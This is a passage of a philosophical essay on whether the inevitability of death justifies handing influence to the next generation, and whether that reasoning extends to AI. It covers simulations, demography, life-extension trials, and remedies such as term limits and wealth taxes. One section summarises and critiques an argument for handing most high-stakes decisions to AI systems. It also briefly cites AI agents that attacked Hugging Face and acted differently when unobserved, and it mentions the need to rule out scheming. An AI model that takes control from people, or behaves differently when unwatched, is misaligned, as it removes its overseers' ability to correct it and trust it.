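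It's hard to know whether he is right, because nobody has lived for 150 years in a young body. Everyone who has had a long life has also had an ageing brain and not much time left. A man of seventy may stop starting new projects because little is new to him, or because he has ten years left and the projects take fifteen. Thomas Nagel, whom Gibson quotes, thought that immortal lives might consist of an endless series of quests and discoveries, and that people would adapt to them as they have adapted to so much else. Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass*, a hostile reply to a later piece, accuses Kass of assuming rather than showing that living longer would make us less human. Jonas's dilemma about memory isn't decisive either, since a woman of sixty has forgotten most of what she did at ten without losing her identity or her present.

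Even if people go stale, it doesn't follow that they should die. A stale professor needs new colleagues, and perhaps should give up her chair. The outsiders who moved into the fields of dead star scientists were often established researchers from elsewhere, so moving people around may provide some of the renewal that Jonas attributed to death. His argument is strongest when there is no more room, because an ageless population that had filled the planet would have to stop having children. While there is still room, the need for renewal is a reason to admit new people and to rotate some people out of the positions that let a few set the direction for everyone else.

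Kass thinks that people can accept leaving mainly because their bodies fail them first. He quotes Montaigne, who noticed that he clung less to life when he was ill, and he expects that people who stayed vigorous would be even less inclined to go. First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) argues that this is awkward for his position, because once death is avoidable, anyone who agrees with him has to choose it, and people can hardly accept something that destroys them when they could escape it. So even two of the defences of mortality support the objection from mortality's claim that people accept their own exit because they have to.

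#### What Liu's simulation can support

In his main simulation, Liu examines what a population keeps when its members die. Each program makes small changes to its own string of ones and zeros to try to match a hidden string, and the more it matches, the more capable it is. When a program dies, a new one replaces it. In one version, the replacement receives an exact copy of the dead program's skill. In another, that skill is lost, but the replacement can read what earlier programs left in a shared store of limited size. In the control version, each replacement starts from nothing, and the population stops improving.

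| | Death means copying | Death means loss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual capability | about 0.93 | about 0.92 |
| Cultural capability | about 0.50 | about 0.93 |

Individual capability is how well the programs themselves do. To measure cultural capability, Liu gave only the shared store to a group of programs that knew nothing, then scored them. Random guessing gets about half of a string of ones and zeros right, so a score of 0.50 means that the programs learned nothing from the store. Liu describes the copied population as individually able but culturally empty.

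As Liu acknowledges, this contrast follows from the design. Programs put their skills into the store only in the version where death destroyed those skills. Liu set this rule in advance, reasoning that programs that can copy themselves don't need a store. Otherwise the store was empty, so no program could learn from it. A further experiment left the matter open by making the habit of passing on knowledge a trait that programs could inherit but that carried a penalty. On average, programs that faced loss then passed on no more than programs that were copied. A weak advantage appeared only when the task was too hard to relearn within one lifetime, and then at one level of difficulty but not at a neighbouring one. In this simulation, mortality makes a shared record necessary for skills to last, but it doesn't lead programs to write one.

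Liu also applies Arendt's idea to AI. A new model starts with what its predecessor had accumulated, so Liu argues that it "inherits rather than arrives" and never has the newcomer's ignorance that makes a real beginning possible. If that is right, AI systems can't renew the world as children do, however capable they become.

The simulation doesn't test this, because it measures progress towards a target that Liu fixed beforehand. No program could begin anything new, whether it started out ignorant or as a copy. The ignorant newcomers also inherit, since they read the store. The simulation does establish that a population can perform well but keep nothing that an outsider could learn from. Whether AI systems are like that depends on how developers make them. Developers often train a new model from random starting values on an enormous body of text, which is closer to reading the store than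 to copying a skill, though some of the text now comes from earlier models.

A comparison with real family trees has the same weakness. Liu calculated the correlation between the status of parents and that of their children. It was about 0.39 among European nobles, and among Chinese elites it fell from about 0.55 to 0.08 between the Tang and Qing dynasties, as examinations replaced hereditary office. Between mathematicians and their doctoral students, the correlation was about 0.05. It was close to 1 in the simulated population that copied its members, but a perfect copy of a skilled program is bound to be skilled.

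A simpler reason to doubt that AI would bring renewal as a new generation does is that a thousand copies of one model may amount to a single newcomer, whereas a thousand children each have a different temperament and history. The model's ideas might still be new to us, so renewal gives some reason to admit AI systems, and more reason to admit several different ones, but little reason to hand everything to one of them.

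### Children

Parents don't usually think of their children as replacements. They want them to do well, which includes having some say over their own lives and the world they live in. Kass thinks that wanting to stay young is "in principle hostile to children", because children are the people who will take one's place. This would be true of a parent who wanted to occupy the only place there was. But most parents who want another fifty years want to spend some of them with their children, and Kass gives no reason to think that they secretly resent their children.

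Love for children would therefore remain a reason to make way even if people stopped ageing. As in the violin maker's workshop, it would mainly be a reason to admit the next generation. It would be a reason for a parent to leave only where staying would harm the child. A man who still runs the family firm when his daughter is 140 has probably stayed too long, unless she has happily started a firm of her own.

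In one of Liu's experiments, programs watched other programs die and leave provisions for their successors, then chose whether to make a sacrifice to do the same. Programs that were subject to loss provided for a successor about 95 per cent of the time, while those that could be copied did so only about 5 per cent of the time. This may not show that ageless parents would stop caring for their children, because the programs had no attachment to anyone. Human parents spend most on their children in the prime of life, when they are meeting the children's immediate needs and not thinking about inheritance.

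Robin Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discussed the limits of such love in *Future Generations*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Hanson imagined a family that has run a grocery for ten generations, until the children decide they would rather write software. Some parents in the past would have disowned them, and he asked how different descendants would have to become before we all disowned ours. Callard recalled telling her five-year-old son that acting wasn't a worthwhile way to spend one's life. He asked whether she would stop loving him if he became an actor.

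The boy's question is funny because the answer is plainly no. Parents keep loving their children despite a great deal of disagreement, which helps explain why people tolerate changes in values between generations. That tolerance is a poor guide to AI because it depends on the relationship. Parents put up with their daughter's strange opinions because she is their daughter, and an AI system would not take her place just by sharing more of their values than she does.

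Someone may come to love a particular AI system and so have a reason to make room for it, but their neighbours would not share that reason. For everyone else, love for their children is a reason to keep some influence for those children.

### People who will outlive us

Samuel Scheffler's lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), later published as *Death and the Afterlife*, start from a thought experiment in which you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler doubts that anyone would be indifferent to this just because they would already be dead. He expects many activities to lose their appeal immediately. For example, a cancer researcher knows that a cure may be decades away, and that most of its value lies in the patients it would save in later generations. She can work happily if she knows that she will die before then, but probably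 not if she knows that everyone will.

The asteroid also kills people we love, and that alone might explain our horror. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has been born for twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but humanity will end with those now alive. James imagined that people would sink into apathy and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler doesn't need every detail to be right for his "afterlife conjecture", which is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after we die. If the conjecture is right, the existence of future strangers matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival.

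Scheffler then considers the objection that people may be calm about the death of everyone now alive simply because they know it's inevitable. He answers that extinction is equally inevitable in James's novel, yet people there regard it as a catastrophe. One might reply that James's characters had expected humanity to continue, whereas we all grow up knowing that we will die. But Scheffler finds it hard to believe that people who had always known they were the last generation would feel confident about their lives.

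This is a good reason to think that inevitability isn't enough to make people calm. It also seems to matter that someone will come after us. But the argument doesn't show that inevitability makes no difference. People may be calm only if they know both that they can't stay and that others will follow. The evidence is also just a novel and some guesses about how people would feel, as Scheffler readily says. In the podcast, Hanson instead guesses that people would be sad, much as colonists on Mars would be if they saw the earth destroyed, but would take their remaining time more seriously.

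Callard accepts the gloomier prediction and finds it disturbing. Humanity will end one day, so there will be a last generation. If their lives have no meaning because nobody follows them, the generation before them was working for people whose lives had no meaning, and so on back to us. She calls this a pyramid scheme. Mark Johnston raised much the same worry in his review of *Death and the Afterlife* for Boston Review, where he called it a Ponzi scheme. Hanson replied that people cooperate in repeated games when they don't know which round will be the last. This explains why they carry on, but doesn't show that they are right to. A better answer is that not all the value of a generation's work depends on later generations. A cure found in 2060 helps the patients of 2060, whether or not anyone is alive in the year 9000.

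Of all the reasons for welcoming successors, this one depends most on death. Scheffler describes traditions, and the hope that later people will share our values, as ways of coping with the fact that we can't stay to look after what we care about. He writes that only survival could give us all of what we want. An ageless researcher could expect to see the cure herself. She would still want colleagues and pupils, and somebody able to carry on if she were killed, so the reason still supports admitting newcomers. But mortals need successors because they are leaving anyway, so this was never a reason for anyone to leave.

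AI systems might carry on our projects instead. Callard asked Hanson whether he would be reassured, if humanity were about to die out, to learn that an alien civilisation would continue. Hanson said he would, and compared himself to an islander who sees lava coming down the hill and remembers that people from another island once visited. He still felt some loyalty to humanity over the aliens, though he wasn't sure how much. An AI that cared about a mathematician's problem could finish it after her death, and one that valued a dying language could preserve its poems. But if no people were left, a cure for cancer would have no patients to help. And while the mathematician is alive and able to work, the thought that an AI could finish her proof may not console her, just as being upstaged by machines did not console Moravec.

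### From admission to succession

The answers for a world without ageing come out as follows.

| Reason | Does it depend on death? | Without death, does it support exit or admission? | Does it extend to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in taking turns | No, and it would matter more without death | Exit from scarce positions, admission elsewhere | Only if AI has interests that count and others can end its turn |
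| Self-government | The case for exit does, the case for admission doesn't | Admission | As a share, if AI has interests at stake; against a complete handover |
| Renewal | Only where the old leave no room | Admission, with some rotation of positions | Partly, if AI systems are varied enough |
| Love for one's children | No | Admission, and exit only if staying harms the child | Only for someone who loves a particular AI |
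| Projects that others continue | Largely | Admission | For projects that don't need human beneficiaries |

Without death, people would still have good reasons to share influence with newcomers, and sometimes to give up a position, but hardly any reason to disappear. This seems to allow an easy compromise with AI, in which humans give AI systems some influence and keep their own share.

Admission is less safe than it sounds, though, because AI systems can multiply so fast. A company could start a billion copies of an AI as soon as it had enough computers to run them. Suppose eight billion people gave an equal vote to every AI system with interests of its own. If there were 792 billion such systems, humans would have 1 per cent of the votes, and succession would have happened without anyone leaving. Children dilute their elders' influence too, but they arrive slowly and spend about twenty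 years growing up among the people whose influence they will share.

### The case for better decisions

None of the five reasons requires the successors to be better at running things. Parents don't test whether their children will govern more wisely than they did. By contrast, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) for the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems because they could decide better than people can. The systems it has in mind would reflect on moral questions and change their values as they learn.

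The essay gives three grounds for expecting this.

- Virtue. Evolution cared nothing for morality when it shaped people, but developers can aim to make an AI as honest and compassionate as they like.
- Intellect. A world with superintelligence will face very hard problems, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting most of them in a race.
- Speed. Some dangers may develop faster than any human can respond.

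Much depends on how bad the alternative would be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world nobody steers towards good values would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on a compromise between reasonable moral views, which in turn would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world. On these guesses, the unguided world would have less than 1 per cent of the value of the best one. History gives some support to this pessimism, since almost every past society did things that now seem monstrous, and it would be odd if ours were an exception.

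These grounds would apply even if people could easily keep control, so at least one defence of AI succession doesn't rely on the claim that nobody can stop it. Later in the essay, Bentham's Bulldog says that humans will probably, and inevitably, stop making most of the important decisions in the long run. But that remark is a reply to readers who fear that AI would develop alien values, and the main case doesn't depend on it.

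That case requires strong evidence, before any handover, that the AI systems aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences and won't fix their present values for ever. They should also have done well at less important work first, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that these conditions rule out today's systems, but also calls existing models nicer and more reflective than people. The evidence for this is largely how they answer questions. An adviser can give excellent answers and still behave badly with power, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face show that a system can act differently when nobody is asking it anything. Good conduct in running a company is better evidence, but a company can dismiss its manager, so it doesn't show how a system would behave if nobody could remove it.

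On intellect, Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over AI decisions to an amateur's veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, which would only make the moves worse. But everybody agrees on what counts as winning in chess, while people disagree about what a good future is. If an AI recommended something that most people found repugnant, they would have no equivalent of a chess win to show whether it was right. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI has surpassed them. That might work for a while, but it becomes less useful the further ahead the AI gets. A patient's right to refuse an operation is a closer comparison than chess. The right doesn't exist to improve the surgery, and patients keep it even when the surgeon knows best.

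The argument from speed supports only a partial handover. A power station already shuts itself down faster than an engineer could decide to, within limits engineers have set. People could let AI systems respond to fast-moving dangers in the same way and still decide the slower questions themselves. Some decisions will also be urgent only because of AI development, which people may be able to slow down.

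Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that a handover would disenfranchise humans by arguing that nearly all future beings with feelings will probably be digital, that humans left in charge may treat them terribly, and that billions of beings would benefit for every human who lost a say. Humans could keep the solar system as a consolation, while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. If vast numbers of digital minds did exist and could suffer, this would be a powerful argument for giving them rights. It's a weaker argument for giving them control, because they could be protected from cruelty without holding a majority of the votes. Those minds also don't exist yet, and whether to create them in such numbers is itself one of the high-stakes decisions, which for now belongs to people.

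Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early handover reversible, with a legal process that let humans take back control. This is hard to reconcile with the chess comparison. If a human veto makes decisions worse, the power to take everything back must be worse still, and if people are right to want that power, they have a reason to keep a veto. The legal process would also be of little use if humans no longer ran the courts, the army or the computers.

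Near the end of the case for reflective AI, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people might come to accept AI as they accept later generations. They already hand the future to generations with whom they disagree, and would mostly oppose fixing today's values forever. Elsewhere the essay remarks that later generations gain control naturally and with time, without anybody choosing to give it to them. They gain it this way because older people die. The argument from better decisions doesn't need the comparison with later generations and fits it poorly. If wisdom and competence settled who should hold influence, ageless people with three centuries of experience might have a good case for keeping it from their own children.

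## What would radical life extension do to succession between generations?

Ageless people are hypothetical, and recent demography gives little reason to expect them soon. Life expectancy nearly doubled over the twentieth century, but the rise has slowed. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* describes a 2024 paper by the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, who studied the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, along with Hong Kong and the United States. In the longest-lived populations, life expectancy had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990. Olshansky expects more people to reach 100 this century, but too few to raise average life expectancy much.

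His explanation is that medicine postpones particular diseases while ageing continues. If doctors save a man from a heart attack at 85, something else will probably kill him before long. Fight Aging!'s *Is Human Life Expectancy Increasing Because Aging is Progressing More Slowly?* quotes a study consistent with this explanation. The study analysed deaths above the age of 80 in twelve countries. After allowing for historical shocks that affected everyone at the time, it found no evidence of a lasting change in how fast individuals age.

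Neither study can show that treatments aimed at ageing itself would fail, because they cover a period when hardly anyone had such treatments. According to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, more than 99 per cent of the research support from the US National Institutes of Health still pays for work on one disease at a time rather than on ageing itself. Olshansky himself calls the present limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and wants more research on slowing ageing.

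### The first trial of cell rejuvenation

One treatment of this kind, partial reprogramming, reached people in 2026. It switches on genes that make an old cell behave like a younger one while remaining the same type of cell. In January, Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the first human trial. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, describes how a virus carries three genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye in people with glaucoma, a disease that can cause blindness. The genes work only while the patient takes a particular antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off. This matters because some researchers fear that reprogramming could turn cells cancerous.

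On 8 October, Life Biosciences reported on the first three participants. All three had tolerated the treatment for 56 days, and two did better on a test of detecting light across their field of vision. These results are encouraging, but the test relies on patients reporting what they see, and these patients knew they had received the treatment. Newsbeast's *Εμμονή με την αιώνια νεότητα για τους δισεκατομμυριούχους της Σίλικον Βάλεϊ* quotes James Tsai, a New York glaucoma specialist who took no part in the trial. He suggested that the treatment may not have fully regenerated the tissue, but may have improved existing electrical signals in patients who still had some sight.

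Even a complete success would rejuvenate only some cells in an eye. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that it hopes to rejuvenate whole bodies someday but isn't attempting that now. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 paper co-written by a cancer biologist, argues that neither reprogramming nor any other prominent proposal is likely to let people live as long as they like, because the parts of a body depend on one another too closely for anyone to stop ageing without serious side effects. This judgement about difficulty doesn't show that the task is impossible, but a forty-year-old today would be unwise to plan on becoming ageless.

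### Longer lives, ageless lives and invulnerable lives

Discussions of longevity often mix up three prospects that would affect succession very differently. With modest extension, people age more slowly or start from better health, gain some decades and then die of old age. With halted ageing, the risk of dying no longer rises with age, but people can still drown or die of pneumonia. With invulnerability, nothing could kill them, but no treatment in prospect offers that. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes the journalist Bryan Appleyard, who used "medical immortality" for a condition between halted ageing and invulnerability, in which neither age nor disease can kill people but violence and accidents still can.

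Modest life extension delays death but doesn't prevent it. If ageing were halted, people would die rarely and in no particular order, so a junior doctor couldn't expect to outlive her head of department. If people couldn't die at all, they would leave their posts only by stepping down.

Some scientists reassure the public that only modest life extension is achievable. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) recounts a radio debate in which David Sinclair, a biologist whose laboratory later did the mouse experiments behind the eye trial, took this position against Leon Kass, suggesting that medicine might lengthen life by perhaps 30 per cent. Kass answered that modest success in science tends to encourage people to go further. De Grey, a biogerontologist who campaigns for life extension, agreed with Kass on this point. By "escape velocity" he meant that people who gain thirty years from one treatment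 may live to receive a better one, which gives them time to wait for the next. This works only if researchers keep finding repairs fast enough, and later repairs might be much harder than earlier ones.

Slowing ageing would make people less ill at any given age and also make them live longer, as *Tragedy and delight* points out, so a society couldn't easily have the health benefits without the extra years. A government that withheld the treatment because it worried about elderly elites would also be withholding a way to prevent dementia and cancer.

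### How slowly an ageless population turns over

If ageing stopped and everyone's chance of dying in any year stayed at *h*, a fraction e^(−*ht*) of any group would still be alive after *t* years. Half of the group would have died after ln 2/*h* years. If *h* were 0.001, roughly the present risk for an American in their twenties, this would be about 693 years.

Now suppose births only replace deaths, so the population stays the same size. After *t* years, the original members make up e^(−*ht*) of the population, and people born since make up the rest. The share born in the last thirty years is therefore 1 − e^(−30*h*), about 3 per cent at *h* = 0.001. When everyone lives to exactly 80, it is 30/80, or 37.5 per cent.

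| When people die | Half of today's adults are dead after | Share born in the last 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| At exactly 80 | 30 years | 37.5% |
| At exactly 104 (lives 30 per cent longer) | 42 years | 29% |
| Ageless, 1 in 100 dies each year | 69 years | 26% |
| Ageless, 1 in 1,000 dies each year | 693 years | 3% |
| Ageless, 1 in 10,000 dies each year | 6,931 years | 0.3% |

Lengthening lives by 30 per cent would change succession less than the increase in lifespan since Jefferson's time already has. Even if ageing were halted, succession could continue at a meaningful rate. Many people in their sixties face a risk of death of about 1 per cent a year, so a treatment that froze everyone in the condition of a healthy sixty-year-old would still leave a fair number of young people around. For a ten-year-old in a rich country, the annual risk is about one in 10,000. If medicine could lower adults'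 risk to that level, the people in charge when the treatment arrived would outnumber everyone born later for nearly seven thousand years.

Births can exceed deaths. If each year brings *b* births for every person alive, the share born in the last thirty years becomes 1 − e^(−30*b*), whatever the death rate. Keeping the share at 37.5 per cent would take about 16 births a year per thousand people. With only one death per thousand, the population would double every 47 years and be about eighty times as large after three centuries. An ageless population can have plenty of young people while it has room to grow, but very few once it stops growing.

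A constant number of births each year produces slower population growth than a constant birth rate. If people in the population where everyone lives to 80 stopped dying but had as many children each year as before, the population would double in 80 years, and people under thirty would still make up 19 per cent of it. The median year of birth would move forward by six months each year instead of twelve. Some defenders of life extension find this reassuring because voters' values would keep changing, only more slowly. That follows if everyone has equal influence, but influence tends to be concentrated in the oldest tenth of the population, which would be renewed far more slowly.

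### Sweden with no ageing after sixty

Demographers have rarely projected how radical life extension would change a real country's population. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010) did so for Sweden in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*, starting from its 2005 population and holding fertility rates at that year's level. In their most radical scenario, in which nobody aged after 60, the population grew by only 22 per cent over a hundred years, from 9.1 to 11.0 million.

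The result seems less strange given how low the birth rate was. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* (2018), the two demographers explain that if women have fewer than two children on average, the population approaches an upper limit even if people live extremely long. If women have 1.5 children each, for example, every generation is three quarters as large as the one before. A first generation of a million people has 750,000 children and 562,500 grandchildren, and all the generations together never exceed four million, even if nobody dies.

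In *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, More gives further figures from the Swedish study. Median lifespans in the radical scenario rose to 134 years for men and 180 for women, while without any intervention the population would have fallen by a third by 2105. More, an advocate of life extension, uses the figures to show that it needn't cause overpopulation. They do show that for Sweden, but they seem less reassuring about succession. A fall of a third would have left about six million Swedes, so the radical scenario contains roughly five million more. Since the treatment changes neither births nor deaths before 60, these extra people would all be over 60. Nearly half the country would be people who would otherwise have been dead, and those who would have been in their sixties and seventies anyway would add to the older share.

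Much depends on the assumption that birth rates will not change. This is plausible because, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* observes, the longest-lived societies have low birth rates. But a treatment that kept women fertile might increase birth rates, since a woman could raise two children in her thirties and two more at ninety. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) discusses a later model of the whole world that does not assume fertility ends in middle age, and that adds energy use and retirement. According to the blog, the modellers probably exaggerate the energy problem because they leave out most technical progress. Gavrilov and Gavrilova acknowledge that there is no single forecast, only scenarios that depend on how many children people choose to have.

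We have a little evidence about what people would choose. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports an unpublished survey that asked 198 members of the British public to compare possible worlds. Sixty-nine per cent preferred a world of two million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. Once lifespans passed about 150 years, respondents began to prefer more people to even longer lives. The sample was small, and respondents did not have to give up a child or a decade of their own lives for the world they chose. But if voters in an ageless society felt the same way, they might accept very low birth rates for a long time.

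### Generations that overlap for centuries

Slow turnover would matter more in a fast-changing world. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reprints Hanson's reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had written about the dangers of AI. Hanson argued that as humanity's capacities grow faster, values change faster too. If lives stay the same length or become longer, he reasoned, each life includes more change, and old people share the world with younger people who are more powerful than they are and whose values they dislike.

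The effects of faster value change and longer life multiply. If values change twice as fast and people live twice as long, the oldest and youngest people alive differ four times as much. With the fifty-fold acceleration that Hanson expects, sixty years of adult life would bring as much change as three thousand years at the present pace, even without life extension. This assumes that people keep the values of their youth. Surveys covering a few years or decades suggest that they mostly do, but no study has followed anyone for two centuries, and people who live that long among others with different values may well come to share them.

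Hanson concluded that Muehlhauser and Salamon's fears had little to do with AI as such, since any sufficiently capable descendants with different values would raise the same fears. One reader of the reprint answered that human generations have quarrelled over which gods to believe in and which enemies to kill, but not over whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computers. This answer seems right about AI. The longer two groups overlap, the more time their differences have to grow, but the length of the overlap doesn't show how different they were to begin with.

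Hanson's point is stronger when applied to ageless humans. A mortal father who dislikes his great-grandchildren's politics won't live under their laws for long, but an ageless father could live under them indefinitely. He therefore has more reason than any earlier parent to control how his descendants turn out. Hanson warned of "value totalitarians", who would try to prevent unwanted changes in values by controlling everything that influences those values. He had AI developers in mind, but ageless parents would have a more personal motive.

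Hanson has also given a reason to think that ageless people might lose their influence anyway. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy run by "ems", copies of human brains that run on computers. An em's hardware doesn't have to wear out, but Hanson expects its mind to become less flexible as experience accumulates, much as old software becomes harder to modify. Younger ems would eventually do most jobs better, and the old ones would retire. If human minds worked the same way, stopping the body from ageing would not be enough to keep a 250-year-old surgeon competitive.

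Like Kass's claim that people go stale, this is hard to test while everyone who has lived a long time also has an old brain. Competition would also remove people only from positions that depend on performance. A landlord who had no new ideas for decades could still collect rent and vote.

### Rulers who don't grow old

The forum essay *Against immortality?* imagines a button that would have stopped people ageing 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 years ago. Its author doesn't feel like pressing it. Many repressive dictators have died of natural causes, and if they had been ageless, one of them might have conquered the world and kept control of it. New ideas might also have met much more repression if the people they threatened had not died of old age. The author would happily lengthen lives by half, but would hesitate to make them a hundred times longer.

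History gives this worry some support. The deaths of Stalin in 1953, Franco in 1975 and Mao in 1976 each opened the way to large changes that the dead man would probably have blocked. But a ruler's death doesn't reliably bring change. In North Korea, power has passed from Kim Il Sung to his son and then to his grandson, with the system largely intact.

One reader cited Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who has argued against the fear of immortal dictators. The essay calls the data on dictators only somewhat reassuring, because they describe the average dictator and the danger lies with the few who are unusually secure. Suppose that, of a hundred ageless dictators, 98 have a 5 per cent chance of losing power in any year and two have a 0.1 per cent chance. After 200 years, the 98 will almost certainly have lost power, but there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the other two still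 rules. Ageing now removes secure and insecure rulers alike. Without it, the rulers who are hardest to remove would slowly accumulate.

Another reader replied that a cure for ageing would also save brilliant and decent people, who far outnumber dictators and are better at cooperating. Dictators also lead dangerous lives, so fewer of them would survive to benefit. That is probably true of most dictators, but the author pointed out that a dictator can direct violence at the people who threaten him. The reader also objected on moral grounds that waiting two centuries for safer politics would let billions of people die of old age, and doubted that the delay would reduce the risk of permanent tyranny more than slightly. Neither side could put a number on that risk. Since the deaths would be certain and the tyranny is speculative, it seems more reasonable to strengthen the checks on rulers than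 to withhold a cure.

Elites in free countries pose a milder version of the problem, and defenders of life extension have a good reply to it. A leading scientist of 65 may not bother to learn a better method so late in her career, but it would be worth the trouble if she had two hundred years ahead of her. The defenders add that as knowledge grows, young researchers must study longer before they can contribute anything new, and that people who could study for forty years might connect subjects that nobody can now master in one lifetime. An ageless population might also have more researchers, if people felt they had time for both children and a career.

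More researchers and longer training would speed up discovery, but the same people could still direct it. A long future also gives people a reason to keep their positions, since an ageless chairman who stepped down might give up centuries in office and would have to watch what his successors did with the firm. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge eminent scientists, even though those scientists had rarely held the formal power to keep them out. An ageless star might therefore deter newcomers just by staying in the field, even if he was eager to learn.

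People also have influence that doesn't come with a position. After a civil war, for example, those who fought might have learned never to trust a stranger. Their grandchildren, raised in peace, could cooperate far more easily, but the veterans would still teach, vote and hire. A company can make a manager retire, whether at 65 or at 350, but no similar rule could end the veterans' influence on society.

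### Term limits, taxes and permission to have children

Term limits are the obvious remedy for positions that few people can hold at once, and they would be even more useful in an ageless society than in ours. If a town elects each mayor for a single ten-year term, about six people hold the office during a sixty-year adult life, compared with a hundred over a thousand years. However, term limits wouldn't guarantee young people a turn. Voters could keep electing 400-year-olds for centuries, and a thirty-year-old candidate would face many experienced rivals who hadn't yet served. A country that wanted young people in its parliament might have to reserve seats for them, as some countries do for women or minorities.

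The bigger weakness is political, because the people whom a limit would remove are often well placed to prevent or repeal it, as China's abolition of its presidential term limit showed. They would care more about the limit if they expected to live for centuries. *Against immortality?* favors the idea of limits but doesn't expect societies to adopt them. It guesses that an ideal society would have immortality and suggests, very tentatively, that ours would be worse for it. If so, legislators would do best to pass the limits early, while the people affected still expect to die at about the usual age.

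Limits on wealth would have to change more than limits on office. Death now breaks up fortunes, because heirs divide them and many states tax them when they are passed on. An ageless person who invested £10,000 at 2 per cent above inflation and spent none of it would have about £3.8 million in today's money after 300 years. Not everyone could do this, since returns would fall if the whole population saved so much. A young person would start with nothing and have to compete with buyers who had been saving for centuries.

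Inheritance tax would take very little from these fortunes. Britain charges 40 per cent above a threshold. If an estate passes to heirs every thirty years, that takes about as much as an annual tax of 1.7 per cent on the same wealth. If only one owner in a thousand dies each year, the tax averages 0.04 per cent a year. To get the same effect, a state would have to tax owners while they were alive, or cap what one person could own. Neither measure would require anyone to leave, although wealth is hard to value and easy to move abroad.

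The treatments could make inequality worse if they are expensive at first. Newsbeast lists Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel, Yuri Milner and Sam Altman among the investors in companies working on reprogramming. If people with this much influence stopped ageing a few decades before everybody else, turnover would slow first in the most powerful positions, where it matters most for succession. Public funding could shorten the wait for everybody else.

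Other remedies would control population size. In *New Methuselahs* (2018), the philosopher John K. Davis proposed giving life-extending treatment only to people who agreed to limit how many children they had. This would address crowding while leaving people free to refuse treatment and have larger families. But it is a poor remedy for stalled succession, because a stable population of ageless people has hardly any young members. It would also tend to concentrate influence among people with few or no children, since those who refused treatment to have larger families would die sooner.

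*Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* considers the same conflict in terms of love. If agelessness for everyone would mean restricting births, someone might decline the treatment so that others could have children. That would be a generous and genuine choice to make way. But each person who declines makes room for only one new person, and if only the generous decline, the people who remain will be less willing to share than before.

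The other extreme is to enforce a maximum lifespan, which John Harris called "generational cleansing". A limit of 80 would fully restore turnover, with people under thirty again making up 37.5 per cent of the population. Yet almost everyone would be horrified by it, even though the pattern of deaths would be much the same if everyone died of old age at 80. Turnover therefore can't be valuable enough to justify killing people. It might still justify withholding a treatment, since letting someone die is often less bad than killing them. Harris would disagree, because he regards saving a life and delaying a death as the same thing. He thought it might be preferable to limit births instead of lifespans if overpopulation became a problem.

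None of these remedies fully replaces the effect of death on influence. But term limits and taxes on wealth would deal with much of the problem without requiring anyone to die. The hardest task would be passing and enforcing them when the people who oppose them could resist for a very long time.

### When handing over to one's children is optional

Radical life extension would make the first premise of the objection from mortality false, because death would no longer force a generation to hand over its influence. Any members who gave up their influence would do so voluntarily, so generational succession would need the kind of justification that people now demand for AI succession. This would narrow the contrast between the two by making handing over to children optional, without making handing over to AI any more acceptable.

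For a single person, the contrast might even be reversed, and making way for AI might be harder to refuse than making way for the next generation. Suppose that everyone can afford the treatment. An architect could then take it and keep working instead of handing her practice to her daughter, unless some rule made her leave. She would find it harder to keep her clients if AI systems designed better buildings at a lower price. For society as a whole, both kinds of succession would depend on laws and on what people agreed to do together.

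Ageless people could owe the young a share in their society without owing them their own places. Imagine a village of a thousand ageless people in which one person dies and one child is born each year. After thirty years there are about thirty young villagers, who need a vote, an education, a fair chance to become the teacher or the mayor, and some way of acquiring land. If the older villagers own every field and never sell, the young will be tenants for centuries whatever the voting rules are. A real share therefore includes some of the property and a turn in the scarce positions. This does not require five hundred older villagers to leave so that the young can run the village, since each older person has as much of a future there as each young one.

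If we count people, thirty young villagers in a village of a thousand are owed about 3 per cent of the say, as any thirty others would be. Someone could object that this gives them no real influence, and that a new generation is entitled to shape its world as earlier generations did. This objection treats a generation as having a claim beyond those of its members. Earlier generations came to run the world because their elders died, and it is doubtful that this entitles later generations to the same opportunity. The objection is stronger if the young are always outvoted on the matters that affect them most, such as their schools, but a village can address this by letting them decide those matters themselves.

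A harder problem is that the older villagers decide how many newcomers there will be. They could keep nearly all their influence and still treat every young person fairly by having very few children. If they had none, nobody would exist to have a complaint. Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, argue that delaying ageing would bring enormous benefits under a wide range of ethical views, because the same number of people would live more and better years. That may well be right about welfare, but a population could stay the same size either by gaining new members or by keeping its old ones. Fairness concerns how ageless people should treat the young who arrive, while whether any should arrive depends on other reasons for wanting them, such as the love of children and the hope of new ideas. Ageless people would have to find those reasons strong enough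 to share a world they could have kept to themselves.

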